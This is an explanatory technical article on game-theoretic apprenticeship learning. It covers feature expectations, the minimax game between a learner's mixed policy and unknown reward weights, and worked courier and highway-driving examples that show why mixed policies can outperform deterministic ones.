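# Mixed policies and worst-case rewards in game-theoretic apprenticeship learning

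## Background: imitating an expert whose reward is unknown

Apprenticeship learning is a variant of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries to collect as much reward as possible. Ordinarily, a designer specifies the reward, a number for each situation the program can get into. In apprenticeship learning, the designer instead supplies demonstrations by an expert, and the learner has to do about as well as that expert on a reward it never sees. Some methods treat the unknown reward as an opponent's move in a game. They usually return several ways of behaving, with a probability of choosing each.

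### Why leave the reward unwritten

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the framework with the example of highway driving. A driver wants to keep a safe following distance, stay away from the curb and from pedestrians, hold a reasonable speed, perhaps favour the middle lane slightly, and not change lanes too often. These concerns are easy to list, but a reward function also needs a numerical weight for each, which determines exactly how much extra risk a given increase in speed is worth. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they did not believe they could specify these weights with any confidence.

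Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, tried to write a reward function by hand for a car with three speeds in a small simulator of a three-lane highway. He wanted the car to go as fast as possible while avoiding other cars. His first reward gave 10 points for each time step at high speed, 5 at medium speed, 0 at low speed, and −100 for a collision. The best behaviour under that reward was to drive fast and stay off the road the whole time, hitting nobody. Syed added a penalty of 50 for leaving the road, and the car returned to the road but had a collision every two seconds on average. With a third set of values, the car still left the road at times. Only the fourth set produced the behaviour he wanted, with the car driving at medium speed. He could confirm that medium was the fastest safe speed because the simulator was tiny, but on a real road each failed attempt would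 have caused an accident.

Most work before 2004 ignored the reward and copied the expert directly, using supervised learning to fit a map from situations to actions. Some work fitted a robot's path to a demonstrated path. Abbeel and Ng pointed out that retracing a path is useless on a highway, where the traffic is different each time. They also held that a reward is the most compact and transferable description of a task. They therefore had the designer list the features that the reward depends on, but left the weights on those features unknown.

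### The decision process and three kinds of policy

The standard model for acting step by step under uncertainty is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ, and a reward. A state should contain everything that helps predict what comes next. In Syed's simulator, a state is the position and speed of every car. Abbeel and Ng remove the reward and call what remains an MDP\R.

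The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts as about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Discounting therefore keeps totals finite even when the task has no end.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Three kinds matter here, and they differ in when they randomize:

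- A deterministic policy assigns one fixed action to each state. It never randomizes.
- A stochastic policy assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. It draws afresh at every step, including each time it comes back to a state it has visited before.
- A mixed policy is a probability distribution over policies. It draws one of them at time 0 and follows that one from then on.

Suppose a delivery robot passes the same fork ten times in a day. A stochastic policy that gives left and right equal probability will most likely go left on some passes and right on others. A mixed policy that gives equal probability to "always left" and "always right" picks one for the whole day, so the robot goes the same way all ten times, and someone who watches only that day sees no randomness.

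Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, draw only from deterministic policies. With finitely many states and actions there are finitely many of these, so one can number them π₁, π₂ and so on, and write a mixed policy ψ as a list of probabilities, one per policy. The list is long even for a small MDP, since 10 states and 4 actions give 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, a little over a million. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* that for every mixed policy, which draws a deterministic policy once at the start, there is a stochastic policy, which draws an action at every step, with the same expected reward.

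### Features, weights and the value of a policy

Features are known numerical properties of a state, such as whether the car has just hit something or which lane it is in. Abbeel and Ng collect k of them in a vector φ(s), with each entry between 0 and 1, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

The reward weights w are unknown. They can be negative, as one would expect for collisions, but their absolute values add up to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. The feature span is the set of rewards that are weighted sums of the given features.

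The value V(π) of a policy is the expected discounted total of its rewards, where the expectation runs over the starting state, the transitions and any randomness in the policy. Putting the weighted sum into that definition gives, in three steps,

V(π) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

= E[w·φ(s₀) + γ w·φ(s₁) + γ² w·φ(s₂) + …]

= w·E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The last step works because w is the same at every time step, so it comes out of both the sum and the expectation. The remaining expectation is a vector of k numbers, the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. Its name is the feature expectations, written μ(π), and the result is

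V(π) = w·μ(π).

Syed and Schapire call the name somewhat misleading, since it abbreviates "expected, cumulative, discounted feature values".

Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment shows what such a vector looks like. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes, avoiding collisions and preferring the right lane. Scaled so that the entries for the car's position add up to one, the estimate was about 0.60 for the right lane, 0.20 for the middle, 0.13 for the left and 0.07 for the verge on the right, with 0 for collisions. In another two-minute drive, the goal was to hit as many cars as possible, and the collision entry rose to about 0.12.

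In this formula, the feature expectations μ(π) depend on the policy and the environment but not on the weights w, and w does not depend on the policy. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under every reward in the feature span, even if they behave differently from moment to moment.

Linearity also settles the value of a mixed policy. Let ψ draw policy πᵢ with probability ψ(i). Once the draw has happened, the run is simply a run of πᵢ, so averaging over the draw gives

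μ(ψ) = Σᵢ ψ(i) μ(πᵢ) and V(ψ) = w·μ(ψ) = Σᵢ ψ(i) V(πᵢ).

A mixed policy that picks a policy worth 10 with probability 0.3 and one worth 20 with probability 0.7 has an expected value of 17. An average never exceeds its largest term, so a mixed policy can't beat the best single policy when the reward is known. Mixing can therefore help only when the reward weights w are unknown.

Each deterministic policy's feature expectations are a point in k-dimensional space. Mixtures of these policies can reach all of those points and everything between them. This set is a solid with flat sides, which Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) call the feature expectations polytope in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*.

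A policy's occupancy measure describes it in more detail. It is the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair, x(s,a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a}], where 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Multiplying each entry by its pair's reward and summing gives the policy's value, and using a feature in place of the reward gives that feature's expectation. The entries sum to 1/(1 − γ). Some papers, including *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025), multiply them by 1 − γ so that they form a probability distribution.

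Feature expectations usually compress the occupancy measure heavily, using k numbers instead of one for every state-action pair. If every state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere, there is no compression, and the feature expectations are the occupancy measure. Syed and colleagues observe that this choice gives the learner essentially no prior information about which policies are better than others. The designer provides such information through the choice of features.

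### Doing as well as the expert

Write π_E for the expert's policy and μ_E for its feature expectations. The aim is a policy π with

V(π) ≥ V(π_E) − ε

for some small tolerance ε, where both values refer to the true reward that nobody has written down. The expert need not be optimal. Abbeel and Ng assume someone who is trying to maximise the reward, without necessarily succeeding. Syed compares the aim with that of ordinary reinforcement learning and finds it easier in one respect and harder in another: the learner only has to keep up with the expert and may fall well short of the optimum, but it has to do so without seeing the reward.

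The learner estimates μ_E from demonstrations by computing the discounted total of each feature in each of several expert runs, then averaging across runs. It can then look for a policy π whose feature expectations μ(π) are close to the estimate. With the weights bounded as above, if the distance between μ(π) and μ_E is at most ε, the values of the two policies differ by at most ε for every allowed w. The learner can therefore meet the aim without learning the weights, and Abbeel and Ng state that their method may not recover them.

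*Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) still uses the MDP without a reward, the linear reward and the expert's feature expectations almost unchanged, but it replaces the computation.

### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

One way to cope with unknown weights is to match the expert. Another is to prepare for the least favourable weights, using the theory of zero-sum games. In such a game, two players each choose a move, and whatever one player wins the other loses.

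Matching pennies is about the smallest interesting case. Each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. The row player wins a penny if the coins match and loses one if they differ. The table gives the row player's payoff.

| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays heads | +1 | −1 |
| Row plays tails | −1 | +1 |

A pure strategy is a single row or column, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over rows or columns. Suppose the column player learns the row player's strategy and then plays the strategy that does best against it, called a best response. If the row player's strategy is pure, the column player picks the other side and the row player loses a penny every time.

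Now let the row player choose heads with probability p. The expected payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. The column player will pick the side that gives the smaller payoff, so the row player is guaranteed an expected payoff of −|2p − 1|. This is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 0. Randomizing evenly therefore gives the row player an expected draw instead of a certain loss, even though the opponent knows the strategy. Syed specifies that the opponent knows the distribution but not the move chosen from it. An opponent who could also predict the move would be far more powerful.

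The order of commitment seems as if it should matter, and for pure strategies it does. The row player gets −1 if forced to commit first and +1 if allowed to reply. With mixed strategies the gap closes, because the column player can also randomize evenly and hold the row player to 0. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this happens in every finite zero-sum game. If M is the payoff matrix to the row player, and p and q are the two players' mixed strategies written as vectors, his minimax theorem is the equation

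max over p of min over q of pᵀMq = min over q of max over p of pᵀMq.

The row player commits first on the left side, and the column player commits first on the right. Both sides equal the value of the game, which is 0 for matching pennies. In Syed and Schapire's game, one player picks a policy and the other picks the reward weights, and the game value v* is a margin over the expert.

Syed argues that, in games generally, planning against a perfect adversary avoids the risk of being too optimistic about the opponent. This approach can seem paranoid when the opponent is unknown but not necessarily hostile.

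### A delivery with three routes

A one-step task illustrates how these ideas relate. A courier has one parcel to deliver by one of three routes, and the task ends with the delivery. The features are speed and quietness. Both depend on the action, which is the choice of route, and Abbeel and Ng's framework allows this without real change. With only one step, no discounting applies, so a route's feature expectations are its two feature values.

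| Route | Speed | Quietness | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| B | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | (0.4, 0.4) |

The reward weights are w = (w₁, w₂), with w₁ for speed and w₂ for quietness. Neither is negative, and they sum to one. This means speed and quietness are both known to be good, and only the trade-off between them is unknown. If the weights were (0.7, 0.3), route A would be worth 0.7, route B 0.3, and route C 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.4.

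Each route is a deterministic policy. A mixed policy that draws the routes with probabilities a, b and c has feature expectations (a + 0.4c, b + 0.4c). The courier acts only once, so a stochastic policy also makes a single draw among the three routes and is equivalent to a mixed policy.

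## The zero-sum game between a policy and a reward

Abbeel and Ng's method tries to match the expert's feature expectations. Syed and Schapire build a zero-sum game from the same ingredients. The learner picks a mixed policy ψ, an adversary picks the reward weights w, and the learner's payoff is its own value minus the expert's value under those weights. The learner commits first, so it looks for the ψ that does best against the most damaging reply:

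v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

The game value v* is the largest margin over the expert that a mixed policy can guarantee under every allowed reward. If a mixed policy ψ* achieves this margin, then V(ψ*) ≥ V(π_E) + v* for any true weights in the allowed set. The game has an adversary choose the weights because the designer does not know them.

Unlike Abbeel and Ng's allowed set, Syed and Schapire's requires the weights to be nonnegative and sum to one, while the features may range from −1 to 1. A designer who knows that collisions are bad therefore has to write a collision feature that decreases when the car hits something. The designer chooses the sign of each feature in this way, and only the relative importance of the features is unknown.

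### The game matrix

Nonnegative weights that sum to one form a probability distribution over features, just as ψ is a probability distribution over deterministic policies. The payoff can therefore take the matrix form wᵀGψ. The matrix G has one row per feature and one column per deterministic policy, and its entries are

G(i, j) = μᵢ(πⱼ) − μᵢ(π_E),

the amount by which policy πⱼ beats the expert on feature i.

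Suppose the expert in the three-route courier example always uses route C, which has feature expectations (0.4, 0.4). Subtracting these from each route's feature expectations gives the matrix.

| | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Quietness | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

If the learner draws A and B with probability 1/2 each, its margin is 0.1 on both speed and quietness. The entries of each column add up to at most 0.2, so the two margins of any mixed policy do too, and the smaller margin is at most 0.1. The game value is therefore 0.1.

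Once the adversary knows ψ, it can always do best by putting all its weight on the feature where the learner's margin is smallest, because a weighted average of margins is never below the smallest of them. Syed and colleagues therefore write v* as the maximum, over policies, of the smallest margin on any single feature.

One can solve the courier game by hand, but even a small MDP has too many deterministic policies for that. Syed and Schapire therefore use a multiplicative-weights algorithm, which doesn't require writing out the game matrix.

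### Why the game value is never negative

If v* were negative, no mixed policy could guarantee doing as well as the expert. Syed and colleagues rule this out when the learner may use any stochastic policy, because the learner can then choose the expert's own policy, which has a margin of 0 on every feature. But Syed and Schapire's learner mixes only deterministic policies, and their expert may randomize at every step, so the learner may not have the expert's policy as an option. It is therefore not obvious that the learner can always do as well as the expert.

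The proof lets the adversary go first:

1. By the minimax theorem, exchanging the two players' order leaves the value unchanged, so v* = min over w of max over ψ of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].
2. Inside the maximum, w is now fixed. The learner faces an ordinary MDP with a known reward, and w·μ_E is a constant.
3. Every such MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic. That policy is one of the columns of G, so the learner can play it, and no expert does better under this reward, not even one who randomizes.
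4. The maximum is therefore at least 0 for every w, and so is the smallest of these maxima. Hence v* ≥ 0.

Steps 2 and 3 use a different policy for each reward. The minimax theorem then shows that a single mixed policy works for all the rewards, but doesn't identify it. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the same exchange of quantifiers for Abbeel and Ng's matching problem, with Arthur as the learner and Eva trying to tell his behaviour from the demonstrator's. Either Eva has one linear test that Arthur can't pass, or some mixture of Arthur's strategies passes all of her tests. Syed notes that he could have avoided the detour by letting the learner mix stochastic policies too. But the matrix would then have uncountably many columns, and the analysis would need measure theory.

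In the exchanged form, the inner maximum for a fixed w is the expert's shortfall, which is the best achievable value under that reward minus the expert's value. So v* is also the expert's smallest shortfall over all allowed rewards, and it is 0 exactly when the expert is optimal for at least one of them. In the courier example, if speed has weight w₁, the best route is worth the larger of w₁ and 1 − w₁, while the expert's route is always worth 0.4. The shortfall is smallest at w₁ = 1/2, where it is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, the same value as before.

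### Known signs

When the designer knows the sign of every feature, v* is positive if some mixed policy has a higher expected total than the expert on every feature, because that policy beats the expert under every allowed reward. Syed and Schapire describe the learner in this case as partly ignoring the expert and relying on the prior knowledge in the features. Syed and colleagues call the margin "a kind of insurance against bad experts". It is positive only when the expert is suboptimal under every allowed reward. An expert who is as good as possible on one feature and careless about all the others keeps v* at 0, because the adversary can put all the weight on that feature.

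The guarantee also depends on the designer having the signs right, and on how the designer measures each feature. Syed asks whether a car would learn to drive differently if the speed feature were in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour, and he constructs a game in which multiplying two of the three rows by the same factor changes the optimal strategy. In the courier example, halving the speed feature changes the speed row to 0.3, −0.2, 0. The best mixed policy then draws route A with probability 8/15, up from 1/2, and the game value falls to 1/15. The courier takes the fast route more often because each gain in speed now counts for less, and at the old probabilities speed would have the smaller margin. The policy changes even though the streets and the expert are the same, because rescaling a feature changes which rewards a weight vector of total size one can express.

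### Unknown signs

Now return to Abbeel and Ng's set, where weights may be negative and their absolute values sum to at most 1. Write d = μ(ψ) − μ_E for the vector of feature gaps. For every allowed w,

w·d ≥ −(|w₁||d₁| + … + |w_k||d_k|) ≥ −maxᵢ |dᵢ|.

The adversary can reach this bound. It puts a weight of 1 on the feature with the largest gap if the learner is below the expert there, and a weight of −1 if the learner is above. So

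min over w of w·d = −maxᵢ |dᵢ|.

The worst case is minus the largest feature gap, so it is never positive, and it is 0 only if every gap is 0. The argument for v* ≥ 0 still holds, since the learner can play a best response to any fixed w. So v* = 0, and a policy attains this value only if its feature expectations equal the expert's. Such a mixed policy therefore exists, even when the expert randomizes.

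For the courier, the even lottery over A and B is no longer safe. Its feature expectations exceed the expert's by 0.1 on both features, so if the customer dislikes speed and w = (−1, 0), it does 0.1 worse than the expert. Only a policy that always takes route C has no worst-case gap. Exceeding the expert on a feature is sure to help only when the designer knows that the feature's weight is positive.

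This is why feature matching guarantees that the learner will be neither much worse nor much better than the expert. Syed and Schapire regard the upper limit as the main drawback of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, because a learner trained on a poor driver's demonstrations will also drive poorly.

Either reward set can imitate the other. To express unknown signs with nonnegative weights, Syed and Schapire replace the features (f₁, …, f_k) by

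(f₁, …, f_k, −f₁, …, −f_k, 0).

For example, with two features and signed weights (0.5, −0.3), the new weights are (0.5, 0, 0, 0.3, 0.2). The weight of −0.3 becomes a weight of 0.3 on the negated copy of its feature, and the constant feature 0 gets the remaining 0.2 so that the weights sum to one. This conversion roughly doubles the number of features and lowers v* to 0.

A designer can also add negated copies of only the doubtful features. Syed proves that any mixed policy attaining v* must then match the expert exactly on each feature that appears with its negative. If the learner had a higher total on such a feature, it would have a lower total on the negated copy. The adversary would put all its weight on that copy, making the margin negative and contradicting v* ≥ 0. If only the lane feature were negated, for example, a car would have to match the expert's use of lanes but could still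 have fewer collisions. The formal margin would still be 0, because the adversary could always put all its weight on the lane feature, so even one doubtful feature removes any guaranteed improvement over the expert.

In the extreme case, Syed gives every state its own feature and also includes the negative of each feature, so the learner has to mimic the expert. With a single feature of known sign, the reward is known and the game reduces to ordinary planning.

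Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, start from the same game but use costs instead of rewards, so the learner minimises and the adversary maximises. They distinguish arbitrary linear combinations of known features from convex combinations, whose weights are nonnegative and sum to one, and note that finding suitable basis functions is not trivial. They instead allow any cost between −1 and 1 for each state-action pair, and the designer supplies one complete guess ĉ, which may be wrong. The game then penalises the adversary by α‖c − ĉ‖², the squared distance between its cost c and the guess, scaled by a number α that the designer sets.

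The prior guess ĉ serves the same purpose as the signs in Syed and Schapire's method. When α = 0, the guess has no effect, and the learner has to match the expert's whole occupancy measure. As α grows, the learner relies more on the guess and less on the demonstrations, which Junca and Leiva intend for cases where the expert may be suboptimal. By the minimax theorem, the learner's expected cost under any cost c exceeds the expert's by at most α‖c − ĉ‖², so the guarantee weakens as the true cost moves away from the guess.

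### The driving simulation of 2007

Syed and Schapire tried the game in the kind of small highway simulator for which Syed wrote rewards by hand, with randomly generated traffic. They used three features, all with known signs:

- The collision feature is 0 when the car is touching another car and 1/2 otherwise.
- The off-road feature is 0 on the grass and 1/2 otherwise.
- The speed feature is 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for slow, medium or fast.

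Syed and Schapire demonstrated two styles of driving. A "fast" expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions, and a "bad" expert drove slowly while trying to hit cars and leave the road. They trained two learners from each expert, one with Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, which matches feature expectations, and the other with their own algorithm for the game. They also ran the game with no expert.

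| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection learner reproduced both experts, including their faults. When trained on the bad expert, the game learner drove faster than that expert, stayed on the road and had no collisions. It did better than the expert on all three features, so v* is positive in this case and the learner beats the expert under every allowed reward.

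With the fast expert, the learner kept driving at top speed but cut collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 per second. Syed explains that slowing down would make it do worse than the expert if the true reward counted only speed. No policy can beat this expert on the speed feature, so v* is 0. Copying the expert would also have attained that value, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the drop in collisions.

A 2008 follow-up by Syed and colleagues supports this. They designed three experts in a similar simulator, each optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two. They then trained learners on each expert with two algorithms that have the same guarantee, the 2007 algorithm and one that solves the game as a linear program. Under the reward that counted only the expert's best feature, both learners exactly equalled the expert. Averaged over 10,000 randomly drawn weight vectors, the fast expert's value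 was 8.25, the linear program's 8.84 and the 2007 algorithm's 9.83, and the order was the same for the other two experts. Many policies tie on the worst feature, and the algorithms break the tie differently. Syed speculates that the 2007 algorithm tends towards strategies that also maximise the second-smallest margin, then the third, and so on.

In the run without an expert, Syed and Schapire set μ_E to zero, so the learner maximises min over w of w·μ(ψ), its own value under the worst-case reward. The resulting car drove as fast as it could without risking a collision. Syed argues that at a higher speed there would be no guarantee of avoiding every other car, so the adversary would put all the weight on collisions.

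In this version, the result depends on the numbers chosen for the features. A car that never crashes or leaves the road gets 1/2 per step on each of those two features, and even a slow car gets 1/2 for speed. Slow and medium tie on their worst feature, so the algorithm must have chosen medium through its tie-breaking. If the speeds were coded as 0, 1/4 and 1/2 instead, speed would be the medium car's weakest feature, and the learner would gain by driving fast some of the time and accepting some collisions. With an expert, this shift would change nothing, because adding a constant to a feature raises the learner's and the expert's totals equally.

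These results come from a toy environment, and the 2007 table gives single figures without any measure of spread. They illustrate the theory, but they don't show how the method would perform on a real driving task.

### A floor on reward instead of a margin

Dropping the expert from the objective need not mean discarding the demonstrations. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, use them to decide which rewards the adversary may choose. They assume that the expert is within ε of optimal under the true reward. A weight vector w is then consistent with the demonstrations if

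w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) − ε for every policy π.

The learner chooses ψ to maximise the minimum of w·μ(ψ) over all consistent w. This objective is absolute because it gives a lower bound on the learner's own reward, whereas v* measures a margin over the expert.

Huang and colleagues show the difference with two routes and two basis rewards. The expert takes the top route.

| Route | Value under reward 1 | Value under reward 2 | Lowest value | Lowest margin over the expert |
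|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top (the expert's) | 100 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 | 90 | −10 |

In Syed and Schapire's game, the learner takes the top route. Compared with the expert, the bottom route would gain 20 under reward 2 but lose 10 under reward 1, and a mixed policy that picks it with probability p could still fall 10p behind.

With ε = 25 in the absolute objective, both rewards are consistent with the expert's choice, because the top route is optimal under reward 1 and 20 short of optimal under reward 2. Every weighted average of the two rewards is also consistent. The top route guarantees 70 and the bottom route guarantees 90. Mixing doesn't help, because a lottery that picks the bottom route with probability p guarantees 70 + 20p, which is largest at p = 1.

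Huang and colleagues call their answer more robust, which is true if robustness is measured by the lowest reward. But if reward 1 is the true one, their learner does 10 worse than the expert it watched, which apprenticeship learning is meant to prevent. The choice between the objectives depends on whether the designer cares more about guaranteeing a level of reward or about doing at least as well as the expert.

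When the learner acts in the expert's own environment, no policy beats the expert by more than the slack ε under any consistent reward. The absolute objective can therefore raise the worst-case return at most ε above the expert's. In the example, ε is 25 and the worst-case return rises by 20. If ε = 0, the expert is optimal under every consistent reward, so copying the expert already gives the highest possible worst-case return.

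The choice of objective matters more when the expert and the learner act in different environments. The relative objective needs the expert's feature expectations in the learner's environment. Huang and colleagues use the demonstrations only to narrow down the weights, so the expert can act in a different environment as long as the features are the same. Several experts can also provide demonstrations, each in a different environment, and the adversary must then satisfy the constraints from all of them.

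Huang and colleagues' gridworld experiment relies on this. The expert crossed a 10×10 grid with four types of terrain, each with its own small penalty, to reach a goal worth 10. The learner then had to cross a 50×50 grid in which a new, fifth type of terrain covered 20% of the squares. A baseline planned its route using the correct penalties for the four known terrains and a random penalty between 0 and 1 for the new one. Over 100 runs, the maximin learner always avoided the new terrain and otherwise favoured the same terrains as the expert, while the baseline sometimes crossed the new terrain. When each step had a 10% chance of going in a random direction, the learner kept farther away from the new terrain but could no longer avoid it entirely, though it still crossed it much less often than the baseline did.

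The learner's caution comes from the objective. Demonstrations that never involve a feature don't constrain its weight, so the adversary can make that weight as bad as the bounds allow. For the same reason, the learner avoids terrain that is harmless or even valuable. The baseline is also a weak comparison, since it guesses at random about the one thing that matters. Huang and colleagues did not compare their method with apprenticeship learning because, they said, apprenticeship learning requires the same environment for training and testing.

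Their second experiment shows how this caution can forgo reward. The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a blue zone to the left of the centre and a yellow zone to the right. One expert had practised with only the blue zone, which carried a penalty of 2 per step, and another with only the yellow zone, which gave a bonus of 2 per step. A learner that had only the first expert's policy stayed in a narrow range near the centre and avoided both zones, so it missed the yellow zone's bonus. With both experts' policies, the learner moved further right, into the yellow zone.

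## Why a deterministic policy can fall short

The courier secures a margin of 0.1 over the expert, who takes route C, by choosing A or B with equal probability. No single route secures that margin. The reason is geometric and applies to MDPs of any size.

### Finitely many points and the space between them

Each route is a point whose coordinates are its feature expectations, with speed on the horizontal axis and quietness on the vertical axis. Route A is at (1, 0), route B at (0, 1) and route C at (0.4, 0.4). Deterministic policies can reach only these three points. A mixed policy is at the weighted average of the points it draws from, so the mixed policies fill the triangle with corners A, B and C. This triangle is the convex hull of the three points, meaning the set of all their weighted averages.

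A larger MDP gives the same picture with more points and more dimensions, and the convex hull is then the feature expectations polytope.

Mixing policies gains nothing when the reward is known. All points in the triangle with the same value w·μ lie on a straight line. As that line moves across the triangle in the direction of increasing value, it last touches either a single corner or a whole edge, including the corners at its ends. The corners correspond to deterministic policies, so at least one deterministic policy is always optimal.

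When the signs of the reward weights are known, a policy has a worst-case margin of at least m if it exceeds the expert by at least m on every feature. With two features, the points that satisfy this condition form a quadrant that extends up and to the right from μ_E + (m, m). Raising m moves the quadrant diagonally away from the triangle. The game value v* is the largest m at which the two still touch, and the point of contact is the learner's best policy.

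For an expert who always takes route C, the tip of the quadrant starts at (0.4, 0.4) when m = 0 and last touches the triangle at (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint of the edge between A and B. No deterministic policy lies at that point. A straight line that last touches the triangle at the middle of an edge also touches both ends of that edge, but the tip of a quadrant can touch the middle alone.

Route C is also a corner of the triangle, but on the side away from high speed and high quietness. It is not optimal for any allowed reward, since it always falls at least 0.1 short of the better of A and B. It would be optimal for a customer who disliked both features equally, with weights (−0.5, −0.5), but the known signs of the weights rule out such a customer.

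This matters for learning algorithms that find policies with a planner, a program that takes a reward and returns an optimal policy for it. A planner given only allowed rewards never returns route C.

### Two experts and three routes

One expert always takes route C, and another flips a fair coin between A and B, which gives feature expectations of (0.5, 0.5). The signs of the reward weights are known in both cases. The table gives each policy's margin over each expert under the worst-case reward.

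| Learner's policy | μ | Expert flips a coin between A and B | Expert always takes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Always B | (0, 1) | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Always C | (0.4, 0.4) | −0.1 | 0 |
| A or B, evenly | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.1 |

Every deterministic policy has a negative worst-case margin against the coin-flipping expert. Route C comes closest, but it falls 0.1 short of the expert on both features. The even mixture matches the expert exactly. No policy can do better, because speed and quietness add up to at most 1, so they can't both exceed 0.5. A learner restricted to single routes therefore can't meet the basic aim of apprenticeship learning in this example.

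The coin-flipping expert is optimal if speed and quietness count equally, because routes A and B are then both worth 0.5. Zahavy and colleagues note that an expert who is optimal for some reward is on the boundary of the polytope. But the boundary includes edges and faces as well as corners, and this expert is in the middle of an edge.

When the expert always takes C, a deterministic learner can match it by doing the same, but cannot guarantee an improvement. A mixed policy that draws A with probability a, and B otherwise, has a worst-case margin over the expert of min(a, 1 − a) − 0.4. It therefore beats the expert under every allowed reward when a is strictly between 0.4 and 0.6.

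In both columns, the best single route is C, which the planner never returns. A learner that calls the planner for several allowed rewards and keeps only one answer ends up with A or B. Its worst-case margin is then −0.5 or −0.4, much worse than if it always took C.

In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) found the same effect in a related problem. A company wants to replace its current policy, the baseline, with one guaranteed to do at least as well. The reward is known, but the transition probabilities are uncertain, so the adversary picks the transitions. Their example has two possible sets of transitions and two actions.

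| | Transitions 1 | Transitions 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Return of action 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Return of action 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Return of the baseline | 2 | 1 |

Action 1 improves on the baseline by 1 under the first set of transitions and by 0 under the second. The reverse is true for action 2. Always choosing the same action therefore guarantees an improvement of 0, while choosing between them with equal probability guarantees 1/2.

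From this example, Petrik and colleagues conclude that the loss from using only deterministic policies "cannot be bounded". They mean that the ratio is unbounded, since no constant multiplied by 0 reaches 1/2. The same is true of the courier example in which the expert always takes C, where the two values are 0 and 0.1. The absolute loss is finite in both examples, and it may not matter to a designer who only needs to do no worse than the baseline.

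### Taking turns instead of drawing lots

A single delivery is a hard case for deterministic policies because it allows only one choice. Suppose instead that the courier delivers a parcel every day, with a discount factor of 0.9, and the expert flips the coin each morning. A reward of 1 per day adds up to a discounted total of 10, so the expert's expected total is 5 on each feature. If the state records whether the day is odd or even, a deterministic policy can take route A on odd days and route B on even days. Its speed total is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, and its quietness total is 0.9 times that, or about 4.74. The worst-case margin is −0.26, compared with −1 for always taking C and −5 for always taking A or B.

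Alternation still falls slightly short because discounting favours route A, which goes first. A longer pattern can even this out further, but the state must then include the position in the pattern. In *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) describe this as trading randomization for memory and add that without randomization an optimal strategy may need arbitrarily large memory.

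They also give reasons why a designer might prefer a deterministic policy even though its worst-case margin is smaller. Randomized behaviour is hard to reproduce and therefore hard to debug. Medical users often dislike it, and a manufacturer wants every unit of a product to have the same design.

### One policy for every reward, or one policy for each

If a mixed policy ψ secures a margin m, its margin is at least m for every allowed reward w. The policies that ψ draws from have a weaker guarantee, which is that for each w at least one of them has a margin of at least m, but it may be a different one for each w.

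The proof takes an average. For any fixed w,

Σᵢ ψ(i) [w·μ(πᵢ) − w·μ_E] = w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ≥ m.

The left side is a weighted average of the margins of the policies that ψ can draw. If all of those margins were below m, their average would be too, which contradicts the inequality. Therefore, at least one of the policies has a margin of at least m under w.

The coin-flipping expert is worth 0.5 under every allowed reward. If the weights are (0.7, 0.3), route A is worth 0.7 and meets the bound, while route B is worth 0.3 and misses it. If the weights are (0.3, 0.7), route B meets the bound and route A misses it. One of the two routes always does at least as well as the expert, but the learner doesn't know which, because it doesn't know whether the customer cares more about speed or quietness.

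For readers who want a single policy instead of a mixture, Syed and Schapire point out that their guarantee must hold for at least one policy in the mixture. This is correct, but choosing that policy requires information about the true reward that the demonstrations don't provide.

### Letting a designer choose

Abbeel and Ng proposed getting the missing information from a person. Their algorithm produces a list of policies and stops when, for every allowed reward, at least one policy on the list is within ε of the expert. The designer can then watch the policies and pick one whose performance is acceptable. The method computes probabilities and returns a mixed policy only if nobody is available to choose.

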